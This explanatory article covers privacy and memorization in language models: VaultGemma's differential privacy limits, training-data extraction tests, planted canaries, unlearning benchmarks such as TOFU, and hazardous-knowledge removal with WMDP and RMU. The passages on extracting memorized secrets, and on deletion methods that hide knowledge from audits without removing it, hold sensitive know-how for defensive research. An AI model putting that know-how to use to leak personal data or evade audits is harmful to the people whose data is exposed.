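VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which need not correspond to a document or a person. Before training, Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, explain informally that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many.

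The formula supports the first half of that statement more firmly when the fact is harder to guess. At ε = 2, including a sequence in the training data can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e², or about 7.4. This limit is very strong if the model would otherwise have a 1 in 10 million chance of producing the last seven digits of a phone number. It is much weaker for a yes-or-no secret, such as whether Alice is getting divorced. The chance that the model gives the right answer could rise from 12 percent to 88 percent without violating the guarantee. The noise calculation above suggests that one sequence would have far less effect in practice, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

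Repetition weakens even the phone number's protection. Google gave some sources more weight than others, so its software could sample the same document up to seven times, although for most sources it sampled documents fewer than three times. The guarantee treats the resulting copies as separate units. By the group bound, the multiplier for c copies is e²ᶜ:

| Sequences that contain the number | Multiplier | Highest possible chance of producing the seven digits |
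|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 2 | 55 | 1 in 180,000 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 1 in 450 |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 1 in 8 |
| 9 | 66 million | no limit |

A single web page could thus produce seven units, even if no one else had copied the number. Removing duplicates before training would help with exact copies, but not with a number that appears on nine different pages with different text around it on each.

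These figures are upper limits, and the chance of a leak may be far below them. Finding out how far requires testing the model.

### Two tests for memorized text

Google's researchers took about a million samples of VaultGemma's training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They counted a continuation as exactly memorized if every token matched and as approximately memorized if it differed by no more than 10 percent. They found neither kind. The same test detected memorization in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy. VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 recipe, so newer methods can't explain its better result.

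Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, ran a similar test on texts that a model was more likely to have memorized. They used 14,460 passages from the Pile, a public collection of text. Each passage appeared there at least five times, and its first 50 tokens always had the same continuation. They excluded passages with trivial endings, such as a repeated word.

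| | VaultGemma | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact continuation, one try | 7.6% | 10.9% |
| Exact continuation, best of five tries | 9.8% | 13.6% |
| At most 10 percent different, one try | 12.7% | 17.1% |

VaultGemma completed about 1,100 of the passages word for word, roughly 30 percent fewer than Gemma 2 2B. Some of that difference may come from VaultGemma's smaller size, because larger models tend to memorize more. Llama 3.2 1B, which is closer to VaultGemma's size but was trained on different data, scored 10.7 percent.

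The two results are compatible because the researchers sampled very different texts. Finding no memorized passages in a million random samples suggests a rate below about three in a million. At that rate, as many as 38,000 of the 12.7 billion sequences could still have been memorized. Frequently repeated passages make up a small share of the data, so a random sample contains few of them, but Diwan and colleagues tested only those passages. The group bound also gives them little protection.

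However, Diwan and colleagues didn't have VaultGemma's training data, so they couldn't check whether, or how often, a particular passage appeared in it. They also couldn't compare the model with one that had never trained on the passage, as the memorization score requires. Some of the 1,100 endings may be predictable from general patterns, like the "John Doe" that Tiwari and colleagues describe. A useful control would be a set of similar passages that were definitely not in VaultGemma's training data.

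One example is hard to explain by prediction. Given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of 40 characters that looks random, VaultGemma produced the second half. A guess would succeed about once in 10²⁴ tries, so the training data must have contained the hash. We can use the privacy guarantee to estimate how often. If the hash were in five training sequences, the model would have less than a one in a million chance of producing the second half. If it were in ten, the chance would be less than 1 percent. These limits come almost entirely from δ, which also grows with the number of copies. So if the guarantee holds, the hash was probably in about ten or more training sequences, and VaultGemma's success with it is not evidence that DP-SGD failed.

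Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 short prompts that asked for contact details and included a common first name. Two of the answers matched public information about real people. The researchers say this isn't calibrated evidence of memorization, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how often a model trained without such records would produce a match.

### Repeating a secret on purpose

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, avoided the problem of unknown training data by planting the secrets themselves. They fine-tuned four models, or trained them further on a smaller dataset, which included 800 email addresses and phone numbers that each appeared between 1 and 50 times. They then gave the models the text that preceded each address or number and checked whether the models produced the address or number itself.

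With ordinary fine-tuning, Gemma 2 2B leaked 47 percent of the secrets that appeared five times and 88 percent of those that appeared ten times. VaultGemma was more resistant, but still leaked 6 percent of those that appeared 20 times and 46 percent of those that appeared 50 times. Its guarantee covers only the data Google trained it on, so a hospital that used ordinary fine-tuning to train VaultGemma on patient records could still expose those records.

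The researchers repeated the experiment using DP-SGD at ε = 5. For 50 copies, the multiplier is e²⁵⁰, so the guarantee puts no practical limit on extraction. Even so, all 9,600 attempts across the four models failed. Drawing ten random answers for each secret also recovered none. Clipping without noise was much less reliable. It delayed extraction in some models but increased it in Gemma 3 1B at 50 copies.

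The models also learned less of what the researchers wanted. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. VaultGemma's accuracy fell from 54 percent with ordinary fine-tuning to 32 percent with DP-SGD, no better than guessing among three answers. A model might leak nothing simply because it has learned so little. Gemma 2 2B is more encouraging, since it still got 74 percent right, down from 87, and leaked none of the planted secrets. The group bound therefore seems to allow for much more leakage than this kind of attack achieves, although a cleverer attack might recover more.

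### More false statements

When a model hasn't learned a fact, it can leave the fact out or make something up. Ramesh and colleagues tested how often private models invent facts. They gave models the titles of Wikipedia articles and had them write the text. Another language model split the text into separate claims and checked each against the real article. The FactScore is the average percentage of claims that the article supports.

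| Topics | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 124 articles | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Science, 231 articles | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Random older articles, 250 | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma and Gemma 2 2B learned from the same mixture of data but scored 6 to 11 points apart, though their difference in size could explain some of the gap. The science result is more surprising, because VaultGemma scored about the same as GPT-2. Editors created those Wikipedia articles after 2020, so VaultGemma's training data probably included them, whereas GPT-2's couldn't have.

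To compare private and ordinary training more directly, the researchers fine-tuned another model, GPT-J, on the same articles with and without differential privacy. On the AI topics, it scored 37.7 with ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 at ε = 16 and 31.6 at ε = 8. The drop at ε = 16 was not statistically significant. GPT-J had scored 32.9 before any fine-tuning, so training on the articles at ε = 8 seems to have done almost nothing to improve its accuracy. The differences were smaller on the science topics.

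The private versions wrote less and were also less accurate. When asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI coding system from Google DeepMind, GPT-J fine-tuned at ε = 16 described it as a first-person shooter game. The non-private version was also wrong, but it placed AlphaEvolve in scientific computing. Graduate students who checked a sample of the AI articles also found fewer supported claims in the private model's writing. They often disagreed with the automatic checker about individual claims, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

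### Flatter predictions

Ramesh and colleagues think that noise causes false statements partly by flattening the model's predictions, which means spreading probability over more of the possible next tokens. They measured this spread by counting the fewest tokens whose probabilities add up to 90 percent, and by the effective vocabulary size, which is 4 if the model divides its probability equally among four tokens. Both numbers were higher for the privately fine-tuned models, and higher at ε = 8 than at ε = 16.

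If a model gives the right birthday a 90 percent chance and noise reduces this to 40 percent, the other 60 percent goes to wrong birthdays. Flattening the probabilities alone may not change which answer the model ranks first, and a user could always ask for the top-ranked token. But the rankings also changed for facts that GPT-J could learn only from the new articles, while they stayed the same for facts it had already learned in its original training, and its accuracy on those barely changed.

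The researchers also reproduced the effect in a simple model that predicts each word only from the previous one. They made up 25,000 statements, each linking a person, a food and a place, and designated 2,000 of them as true. The model learned from 200 samples of the true statements by counting which words followed which. Adding noise to the counts gave some probability to word pairs that had never occurred together, and the more noise they added, the more false statements the model produced.

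### Facts seen once

Even without noise, rare facts lead to errors. Ramesh and colleagues use a theorem that Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, which says roughly:

> rate of false statements ≥ (share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data) − (miscalibration)

Miscalibration is the difference between the model's probabilities and the true frequencies of facts. To see why facts seen once matter, suppose that 20 percent of the birthday statements in a collection of obituaries concern people who appear only once. From this share, statisticians can estimate that the next obituary will give a birthday new to the collection about 20 percent of the time. A perfectly calibrated model should therefore give about 20 percent of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. It cannot distinguish the few true ones from the many false ones, so nearly all of that 20 percent becomes false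 statements.

A model can do better than this by being overconfident about facts it has seen. Miao and Kearns showed in 2026 that repeating selected training examples could reduce false statements by up to 40 percent. Differential privacy also makes a model miscalibrated, but less usefully, because its noise moves probability away from the facts in the training data.

The bound suggests a plausible explanation for why VaultGemma scored lower than Gemma 2 2B, though it doesn't explain the gap by itself because it applies to both private and non-private models. An ordinary model can memorize a birthday from one obituary and repeat it correctly, while a private model can hardly use that obituary at all. The private model learns hardly more about a fact that appears in one sequence, or perhaps in a few dozen, than about one that appears in none.

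### How often must a fact recur?

Ramesh and colleagues tried to measure this directly with made-up facts, such as the name of a fictional country's capital. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per epoch (one pass through the data), and training lasted 15 epochs. They trained a pretrained GPT-2 and a copy with random parameters. They counted a fact as learned if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 50 percent.

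Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30, it needed 60 repetitions per epoch, or 900 in total. At ε = 13 or below, it didn't learn even the facts repeated 60 times per epoch. The untrained model did worse. It needed 30 repetitions per epoch even at ε = 1,311, and learned nothing at any stricter setting.

The paper gives two thresholds for the pretrained model at ε = 1,311: 30 repetitions per epoch in one sentence and 7 in another. The lower figure seems more likely, because Ramesh and colleagues contrast it with the 30 that the untrained model needed. Either way, a training method can evidently lose facts long before its formal guarantee becomes useful, since an ε of 1,311 guarantees practically nothing.

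But these thresholds are a poor guide to a model like VaultGemma. They come from a dataset with only 580 sentences per epoch, trained on in batches of about 64. At the strictest privacy setting, the noise in the average gradient, relative to the clipping limit, was about 13,000 times VaultGemma's. That much noise probably damages the model's general abilities as well as hiding individual facts. Planting facts at known frequencies in a dataset of billions of sequences would be more informative, though few organizations could afford to do it.

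### Larger models and whole users

Google's model card describes VaultGemma as the largest open language model pretrained with differential privacy at the time of its release. No larger one seems to have followed. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) credits VaultGemma's developers with the first such model at the 1-billion-parameter scale. In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used VaultGemma as the example of private training at production scale before turning to private fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning needs much less computation, but it does not protect whatever the original model memorized.

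Researchers have made more progress on the choice of privacy unit. Sinha and McKenna write that when it is clear which data belongs to whom, protecting everything from one user would be better than protecting sequences. Google already trains models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, in roughly this way. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest system, in which phones encrypt their data before uploading it. Only programs that Google has published in advance can decrypt the data, and they run inside secure hardware that is meant to keep even the system's operators out. Outside experts can inspect the programs to check how they add noise.

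Because the system collects the data before training begins, it can control how often it uses each phone's data. In the older system, this depended on which phones were available, and engineers had to set a minimum time between one phone's contributions. The new system can use every phone's data equally often and space out the uses as widely as possible. This lets Google train more accurate models with smaller privacy budgets.

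If Alice types her phone number in fifty messages on one phone, a guarantee for the whole device covers all fifty together, whereas VaultGemma's would treat them as up to fifty separate units. But the device-level guarantee would still count Bob's messages about Alice's divorce as Bob's data. A developer can't simply sort web text by user, because a page may have an unknown author, quote several people and describe others.

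## Invented people: planting facts in models and deleting them

When a model gives a real person's birthday correctly, researchers may not know how many training pages contained the date or whether it could be inferred from other pages. They can avoid this problem by inventing a person, choosing the birthday, and deciding how often it appears in the training data. A correct answer must then come from the planted text or from a guess.

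Researchers call such planted text a canary. *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to a 2019 paper by Nicholas Carlini and others, which added canaries to training data and measured how well an attacker could extract them. The 2026 study uses 5,000 synthetic patient records and 100 extra patients, each of whom takes a drug with a made-up name such as "Mabsartinib". The extra patients' records appear between 1 and 64 times.

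After ordinary fine-tuning, more copies generally made a drug name easier to recover. Software that removed names, phone numbers and addresses gave little protection, because a drug name isn't an identifier. DP-SGD still protected the drug names at 64 copies, as did using another language model to replace each record's distinctive details before training.

Some canaries are easier to guess than others. The drug names in the 32-copy group, for example, were unusually hard for the models to predict even before fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues therefore compare each result with the predictions of a model that never saw the records.

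### Hubble's paired models

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) planted text during models' original training rather than in fine-tuning. Its eight main models form four pairs. In each pair, one model learned from ordinary web text and the other from the same text with planted passages inserted. The models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

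The researchers randomly assigned most planted items to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Together, the copies made up only 0.08 percent of the smaller collection. To keep the counts accurate, they removed 7,540 web documents that matched planted text.

Some of the planted items are biographies, including one of Dora Sloan, an American competitive diver born in Phoenix on May 15, 1968, which lists an email address and a random identification number. The researchers chose names to suit people's nationalities, so a model might guess that Sloan is American without having seen her biography, but it could not guess her identification number. A model's accuracy on the people assigned zero copies shows how much it can get right by guessing.

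An attacker who already knew most of a biography could recover the rest fairly easily. With 16 copies of the biography in its training data, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens picked the right detail from a list of candidates almost every time. Attackers who knew only the person's name did much worse.

More copies of a biography also make it easier to tell whether it was in the training data. The table shows how often the best of four standard tests ranks a planted biography above one the model wasn't trained on, for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Guessing would score 50 percent.

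| Copies in the training data | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted biography ranked higher | 57% | 69% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Wei and colleagues also planted chats between users with random usernames, whose messages hinted at personal details such as their jobs and hobbies. The models did little better than chance when asked to match a username to one of ten personal descriptions. But when they were given a description and ten usernames, the best result was 34 percent correct, for chats that appeared 64 times. The models had therefore learned the link between user and description even though the first test didn't detect it, so a failed attack is only weak evidence that a model doesn't hold a fact.

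In another version, every copy of a biography was worded differently. When there were many copies, attackers who knew only a person's name did better against the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the reworded copies than against the one trained on identical copies. Varied wording seems to help a model learn the fact itself rather than a fixed string. Privacy methods that look only for repeated passages can miss these reworded copies.

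Training on more data and placing the planted text early in training both reduced memorization. Models trained on 500 billion tokens needed more copies of the same text to memorize it than models trained on 100 billion. In 1-billion-parameter models, when the text appeared only in the first quarter of training, the model showed no sign of having memorized it by the end of training. When the text appeared only in the last quarter, attackers could extract more of it than when it was spread throughout.

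Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early in training. This could help when a developer wants to use a whole source despite considering it risky. It helps less with secrets scattered across the web, since a developer who could identify them could leave them out instead.

### Completing text that was deleted

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that reproduces a long passage of web text word for word has memorized it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, they deleted such passages from the training data and trained again from scratch.

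Researchers trained language models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 passages. The researchers then removed every exact copy of these 50-token passages from the data and trained a new model, which still completed about 40 percent of the passages word for word.

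Many of the surviving passages came from web templates. A genealogy site, for example, has the same questions about where a family came from and what its crest looks like on its pages for the Irish McSweeneys and the English Ragsdales. Deleting the McSweeney passage leaves the pattern on other pages. The researchers searched the data for a random sample of the surviving passages and found near-duplicates of every one.

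They also tried a much stricter filter, which removed any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target passage. The retrained model completed only about 1 percent of the passages, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. But the filter removed about 31 percent of all the training text, compared with 0.05 percent for exact deletion, so it must also have taken out a great deal of harmless text.

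*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the exact-deletion experiment with 1,000 passages and a different model. Many of the passages this model could complete before deletion were software licenses and other boilerplate, which again appear in many slightly different versions.

Liu and colleagues also produced the effect deliberately. They took texts too recent for the models to have seen, such as an excerpt from a news article, and made up to 2,000 corrupted copies of each. In one version they replaced about half the tokens with random ones, choosing different positions in each copy. After fine-tuning on these copies, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original text, although the training data didn't contain any long stretch of it.

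Word-for-word reproduction therefore doesn't prove that the exact passage was in the training data, or that deleting it would have mattered. The model may have drawn on near-copies, fragments or a template instead. Reproduction is stronger evidence when the text is a long random string, such as the hash that VaultGemma completed, because no template could supply it.

### Discounting what a model could guess

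Tiwari and colleagues' "prior-aware" metric counts a continuation as memorized if its likelihood after its own opening exceeds a threshold m, and if that likelihood divided by its average likelihood after random openings exceeds a threshold n. They use this ratio in place of retraining.

The first test is whether an attacker could realistically extract the continuation. For four-token names, the researchers set m at 0.01, so an attacker would need about 100 tries on average. For the second test, they set n separately for each model, using the average ratio for text that language models are known to predict easily.

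For the largest Llama and OPT models studied, between 55 and 90 percent of the sequences that passed the first test failed the second. The name in "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" was only 3 times more likely after the sequence's own opening than after random ones, while a name in a line of computer code about a "South Atlantic Sea Zone" was 4,052 times more likely. Even among sequences that appear only once in the training data, about 40 percent were common text, which counting documents would have classed as rare.

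To check the metric, Tiwari and colleagues removed 50 passages from a small model's training data, one at a time, and retrained it. The results correlated with the metric's scores at 0.71, so the metric is a useful but imprecise substitute for retraining. The 55 to 90 percent figure also depends on the researchers' choice of n.

The ratio is also limited when a secret has few possible values, because it can never exceed 1 divided by the secret's average likelihood after random openings. If "yes" follows 2 percent of random openings, its ratio can't exceed 50, even if the model learned from a single message that the answer to "Is Alice getting divorced?" is yes. The ratio seems better suited to phone numbers and unusual names.

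In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that most measures of memorization compare a model with some reference, and that the choice of reference decides what counts as memorization. If the reference were random guessing, even good grammar would count. They instead split a dataset in half, train a model on each half, and compare the two. Both models learn the patterns common to the two halves, so these cancel out. A fact found in only one half remains as a difference, because the model trained on that half is more confident about it.

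In one experiment with invented job applicants, each applicant had a portal number calculated by an unstated rule from six details in their file. When the rule was easy, the model learned it and memorized almost nothing. When the rule was too hard to learn, the model linked each number to the applicant's name and identification code. Whether a number was part of a general pattern or an individual secret therefore depended partly on what the model could learn.

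The researchers also turned the comparison into a training method that penalizes the model whenever it gives a word or word-piece much more probability than the reference does. On student essays and medical cases, this method brought memorization close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of usefulness, whereas differential privacy lost most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

This is close to what a developer would want from a method that keeps general patterns and drops individual secrets. But the comparison assumes that each secret lies in only one half of the data, so, like the memorization score, it would miss the company credit card number. A similar method for image models would probably also suppress the only photograph of a rare bird.

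### What deletion should achieve

The same comparison with a model that never saw the data can define deletion. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, start with a training dataset D and a forget set F, the examples to remove. The retrained reference is a model trained from scratch on D without F. Deletion is exact if the edited model has the same probability distribution as the retrained reference. The definition uses distributions because training is partly random.

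An approximate version requires, for every set S of possible models,

> Pr[edited model ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[retrained model ∈ S] + δ

and the same with the two models swapped. This has the same form as differential privacy, which provides the protection in advance: a privately trained model already satisfies the condition for any one privacy unit, without editing. An ordinary model has to change after training to satisfy it.

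Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for this goal, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. Under either name, an edited model should lose what it could have learned only from the forget set and keep everything it would have learned from the remaining data. Nobody has to decide in advance which facts are general and which are secret, because this can be determined by comparison with the retrained reference model.

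A developer with enough compute to train the reference, though, wouldn't need to edit the old model, so researchers test deletion methods on small problems where retraining takes little compute.

### TOFU's fictitious authors

The best-known test is *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which is built around 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each one, covering details such as their books, birthplaces and parents' jobs. In an early version, most of the authors were born in the 1970s, and their book titles were full of words like "echoes" and "whispers". The researchers then specified many of the details themselves, which made the authors more varied and harder to guess.

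The researchers fine-tuned models on all 4,000 questions, then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors. For comparison, they fine-tuned another model only on questions about the authors to keep. Because nothing else mentions these authors, removing the 20 examples about one from the training data should remove everything the model knows about that author. This isn't true of a real person who appears in many documents.

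A model may stop repeating an answer's exact wording but still know the fact. To detect this, the researchers had GPT-4 write a reworded correct answer and five wrong ones in the same style. For an author of historical fiction, a wrong answer might say romance. They then calculated:

> truth ratio = (average likelihood of the wrong answers) ÷ (likelihood of the reworded correct answer)

Each likelihood is a geometric mean over the answer's tokens, so long answers aren't at a disadvantage. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the correct one gets 0.5, the ratio is 0.2. If all the answers are equally likely, the ratio is 1.

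The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the edited and retrained models' truth ratios across all the questions in the forget set. It finds the point where the two distributions differ most. Suppose 70 percent of the edited model's ratios are below 0.5, compared with 50 percent of the retrained model's, and no other cutoff gives a gap larger than these 20 points. The test converts this gap into a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. TOFU calls the p-value "forget quality" and uses 0.05 as the usual threshold for passing.

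The same gap can pass or fail depending on the size of the forget set. With 40 questions about two authors, a 20-point gap gives a p-value of about 0.4, which passes easily. With 400 questions about twenty authors, the same gap gives a p-value of about 2 in 10 million, which fails. A pass only means that the test found no difference, and differences are harder to detect with a small forget set.

### Early failures and newer scores

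The first results, in January 2024, were poor. Maini and colleagues tried four methods. The first, gradient ascent, reverses normal training to push the model away from the answers in the forget set. Two variants of it were also meant to preserve the model's answers about the other authors. The fourth method trained the model to say "I do not know".

No edited version of Llama 2 got a p-value above 0.01 when there were two invented authors to forget. With more authors, some models scored well but became unusable. One edited model, asked about an author's career plans, ended its answer with "running running running".

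The damage was greatest for knowledge closely related to what was being removed. As one method removed ten fictitious authors from Llama 2, the model's answers about the other fictitious authors got much worse. Its answers about real authors declined less, and those about general facts hardly changed. Maini and colleagues call this overlap between the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep "entanglement".

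TOFU remains one of the most widely used tests of deletion, according to *UnlearningSoup* (2026). Later methods have scored far better on it. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) describes a method that corrects the model's predictions using a second model that has learned the forget set. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) limits how far training can push a small set of added parameters. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) changes a model's internal activity while it answers.

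| Source | Authors to forget | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues, four methods on Llama 2 | 1% | at most 0.01 |
| *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* | 1% | 0.99 |
| *Stable Forgetting* | 10% | about 0.9 |
| *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, two model sizes | 1% | 0.77 and 0.92 |
| The same method | 5% | below 0.05 |

These scores come from different models and settings, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The 0.99 is also the best result from any stage of training, so it somewhat overstates the method's performance. Success is still far from routine. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) compares seven methods on three model families, and only one gets a p-value above 0.1 while keeping the model about as useful as before.

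Even a very high p-value doesn't show that a model has lost the facts. A method that acts only while the model answers leaves the parameters unchanged, so the facts are presumably still in them. Such a method is an external filter by Yoon and colleagues' definition.

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, found a more basic problem with the score. After they used gradient ascent to make a model forget two invented authors, the p-value rose from about 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻⁵, which still fails the test but looks like great progress. The model could still recite some of the original answers perfectly, including that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The truth ratio did not detect this because it uses reworded answers. When the researchers used the original wording, the p-value fell to about 10⁻³¹.

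One proposed test generates many answers from both the edited and retrained models and measures how probable each model's answers are under the other. By this measure, many deletion methods left the edited model further from the retrained one than it was before deletion.

### Looking inside edited models

Researchers can also look for deleted facts inside the model. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, examined 398 publicly available models from which researchers had tried to remove 20 TOFU authors, using eight methods. They asked questions that pointed to a deleted author without giving the name. When a model didn't produce the name, they translated its intermediate calculations into likely words and checked whether any part of the name was among the top ten.

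A model never trained on text about the author will sometimes pass this check by chance, so the researchers used a scale where 0 matches the retrained reference and 1 matches the original model before deletion. The median score was 0.69, and 85 percent of the models retained more access to the names than the reference did. Results varied widely by method, and one method had a median of 0.

Song and colleagues also fine-tuned edited models on some of the deleted authors, then asked about others who weren't in the fine-tuning data. Models with higher scores tended to recover more of the deleted knowledge, and sooner, although the scores couldn't predict which facts would return.

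When the researchers trained models to lower this score directly, it fell, but the models recovered more knowledge afterwards. The training had apparently hidden the names from the check. A measure of deletion can therefore stop working once developers train against it, which is also a reason to be cautious about high TOFU scores.

Another limitation of TOFU is that its models learn about the invented authors in a short round of fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues tested deletion on facts from original training. They took the Hubble biographies that appeared 256 times and tried to delete half of them while keeping the other half. None of the three methods succeeded. Any that made the model forget the chosen people also damaged its knowledge of the people it was supposed to keep. The methods seem to have removed knowledge of this kind of biography in general rather than knowledge of particular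 people.

### When correct deletion leaves the answer in place

Even perfect deletion may not stop a model from giving the right answer, because the retrained reference can sometimes guess it. Before any training on the fictitious authors, Llama 2's answers already had a word-overlap score of 0.36 with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of this probably comes from repeating words in the question, but some details, such as an author's genre, are also easy to guess because there are few options. If the reference would guess "historical fiction", a correctly edited model should too.

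The reference model can also learn the answer from data outside the forget set, such as Bob's messages about Alice's divorce. An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how common this can be. They retrained models on only the data that correct deletion would leave, and the models still completed about 40 percent of the deleted passages. The researchers warn that deletion alone may not stop a model from producing harmful text.

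A low score on the forget set can therefore mean that deletion has gone wrong. Yoon and colleagues point out that many studies reward a model for failing to produce the original answer without checking what a retrained model would output. A model that produces nonsense about every deleted person would look ideal by that measure.

### Why a refusal is not deletion

Training a model to say "I don't know" can stop it from giving the answer without removing the knowledge. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) reports that when Llama 2 was trained this way to forget 20 authors, its overlap with the correct answers fell to 0.06, far below the 0.36 of a model retrained without those authors. But its truth ratios still differed greatly from the retrained model's (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁸).

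Song and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Models trained to reply in this way had a median score of 1.00, so the deleted names were as accessible inside them as before. Someone with a copy of such a model might recover the facts by fine-tuning it further.

A refusal can also reveal a deletion. A model retrained without an author's data may well make up a plausible genre or birthplace for that author, as it would for any unfamiliar name. If the edited model refuses only questions about certain people, an observer can work out whose data someone wanted removed.

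Refusals can still be useful. The Spanish engineer whose phone number chatbots gave out would mainly want them to stop, and a reliable refusal would achieve that even if the number remained in the parameters. A patient who withdraws permission to use a medical record has a different claim, which deletion would honor even if the model could still guess the diagnosis from what it had learned about other people.

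## Hazardous knowledge: removing something many documents teach

TOFU's fictitious authors are easy to delete in one respect, because only the forget set mentions them. Knowledge that could help someone build a weapon is much harder to remove. Thousands of textbooks, papers and manuals contain parts of it, and a developer can collect only some of them. If the developer removed the influence of those documents, the model would still have learned the same things from the rest.

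### Circles and a star

Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish unlearning from untraining for this reason. Both start from a training dataset D and a forget set S, but they aim to match different reference models:

> untraining: a model trained on D without S
>
> unlearning: a model trained on D without S_full

S_full contains every example in D of the concept or behavior the developer wants to remove, while S may contain only a sample of them. If S contains all of S_full, the two goals are the same.

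The paper illustrates this with a model that has learned to recognize shapes. The forget set consists of two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still recognizes the two circles, because it could have learned from other circles in the data. It no longer recognizes the star, because there are fewer other stars to learn from. After unlearning, the model fails on every circle and every star, including those outside the forget set, but still recognizes the other shapes.

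Untraining one example from a model trained with differential privacy takes practically no change to the model. Unlearning the concept behind that example would still take a large change, because the model may have learned the concept very well from all the examples together.

Hazardous knowledge therefore counts as general knowledge under differential privacy. If 500 papers describe a laboratory technique, each paper would have a memorization score near zero, like a patient's row in the smoking table. Private training could keep a model from learning a recipe that appeared in a single document, but the model would still learn the technique.

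Tests designed for untraining can also mislead here. A common test checks whether an observer can tell that a document was in the training data. A model might pass this test for every paper in the forget set and still explain the technique. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which untraining methods failed badly when researchers had found only some of the corrupted examples.

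### What WMDP tests

Much of the research on removing hazardous knowledge uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released 4,157 questions in *The WMDP Benchmark*, and the version that appeared at a conference later that year has 3,668.

The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge, because publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers. Experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous kind, is closely related to it or is part of it. The topics include the history of biological weapons and the use of common hacking tools. They fall between textbook knowledge that a model should keep, such as what mitochondria do, and actual instructions, which the benchmark leaves out.

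The researchers also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. The models they tested scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after an attempt to remove the knowledge. This suggests the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the withheld ones.

### How RMU changes a model's activations

The removal method that accompanies the benchmark is called RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. RMU tries to make these numbers meaningless when the text is hazardous. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the main steps:

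1. Choose a layer, a random direction u (a list of numbers with a total length of 1) and a constant c.
2. Give the model hazardous passages, and train it so that the layer's activations move toward c × u, whatever the passage is about.
3. Give it harmless passages, and train it so that the activations stay close to those of the original model.

The training minimizes a sum of two squared distances, with a weight α that sets how much the harmless text counts:

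> loss = (distance from the activations on hazardous text to c × u)² + α × (distance from the new activations on harmless text to the original ones)²

Suppose a layer produces only two numbers per token, u is (0.8, 0.6) and c is 5. The outputs for two hazardous tokens, originally (2, −1) and (0, 3), both move toward cu, which is (4, 3), so later layers can't distinguish them. A harmless token's output of (1, 2) should stay roughly the same.

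Li and colleagues trained on biology papers and on passages about hacking from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, rather than on the test questions. They hoped that the effect would extend to the rest of each subject. This makes their work an attempt at unlearning in Triantafillou and colleagues' sense. Researchers who edit a large model may not know whether their forget set was in its training data.

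The scores below come from CUT, the first version of the method, which used the same two-part loss but a less arbitrary target. The researchers compared the model's activations for "You are a novice at" a topic with those for "You are an expert at" it, and pushed the model toward the novice activations. MMLU is a general test of 57 school and professional subjects. Guessing would score 25 percent on all three tests.

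| | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, before | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
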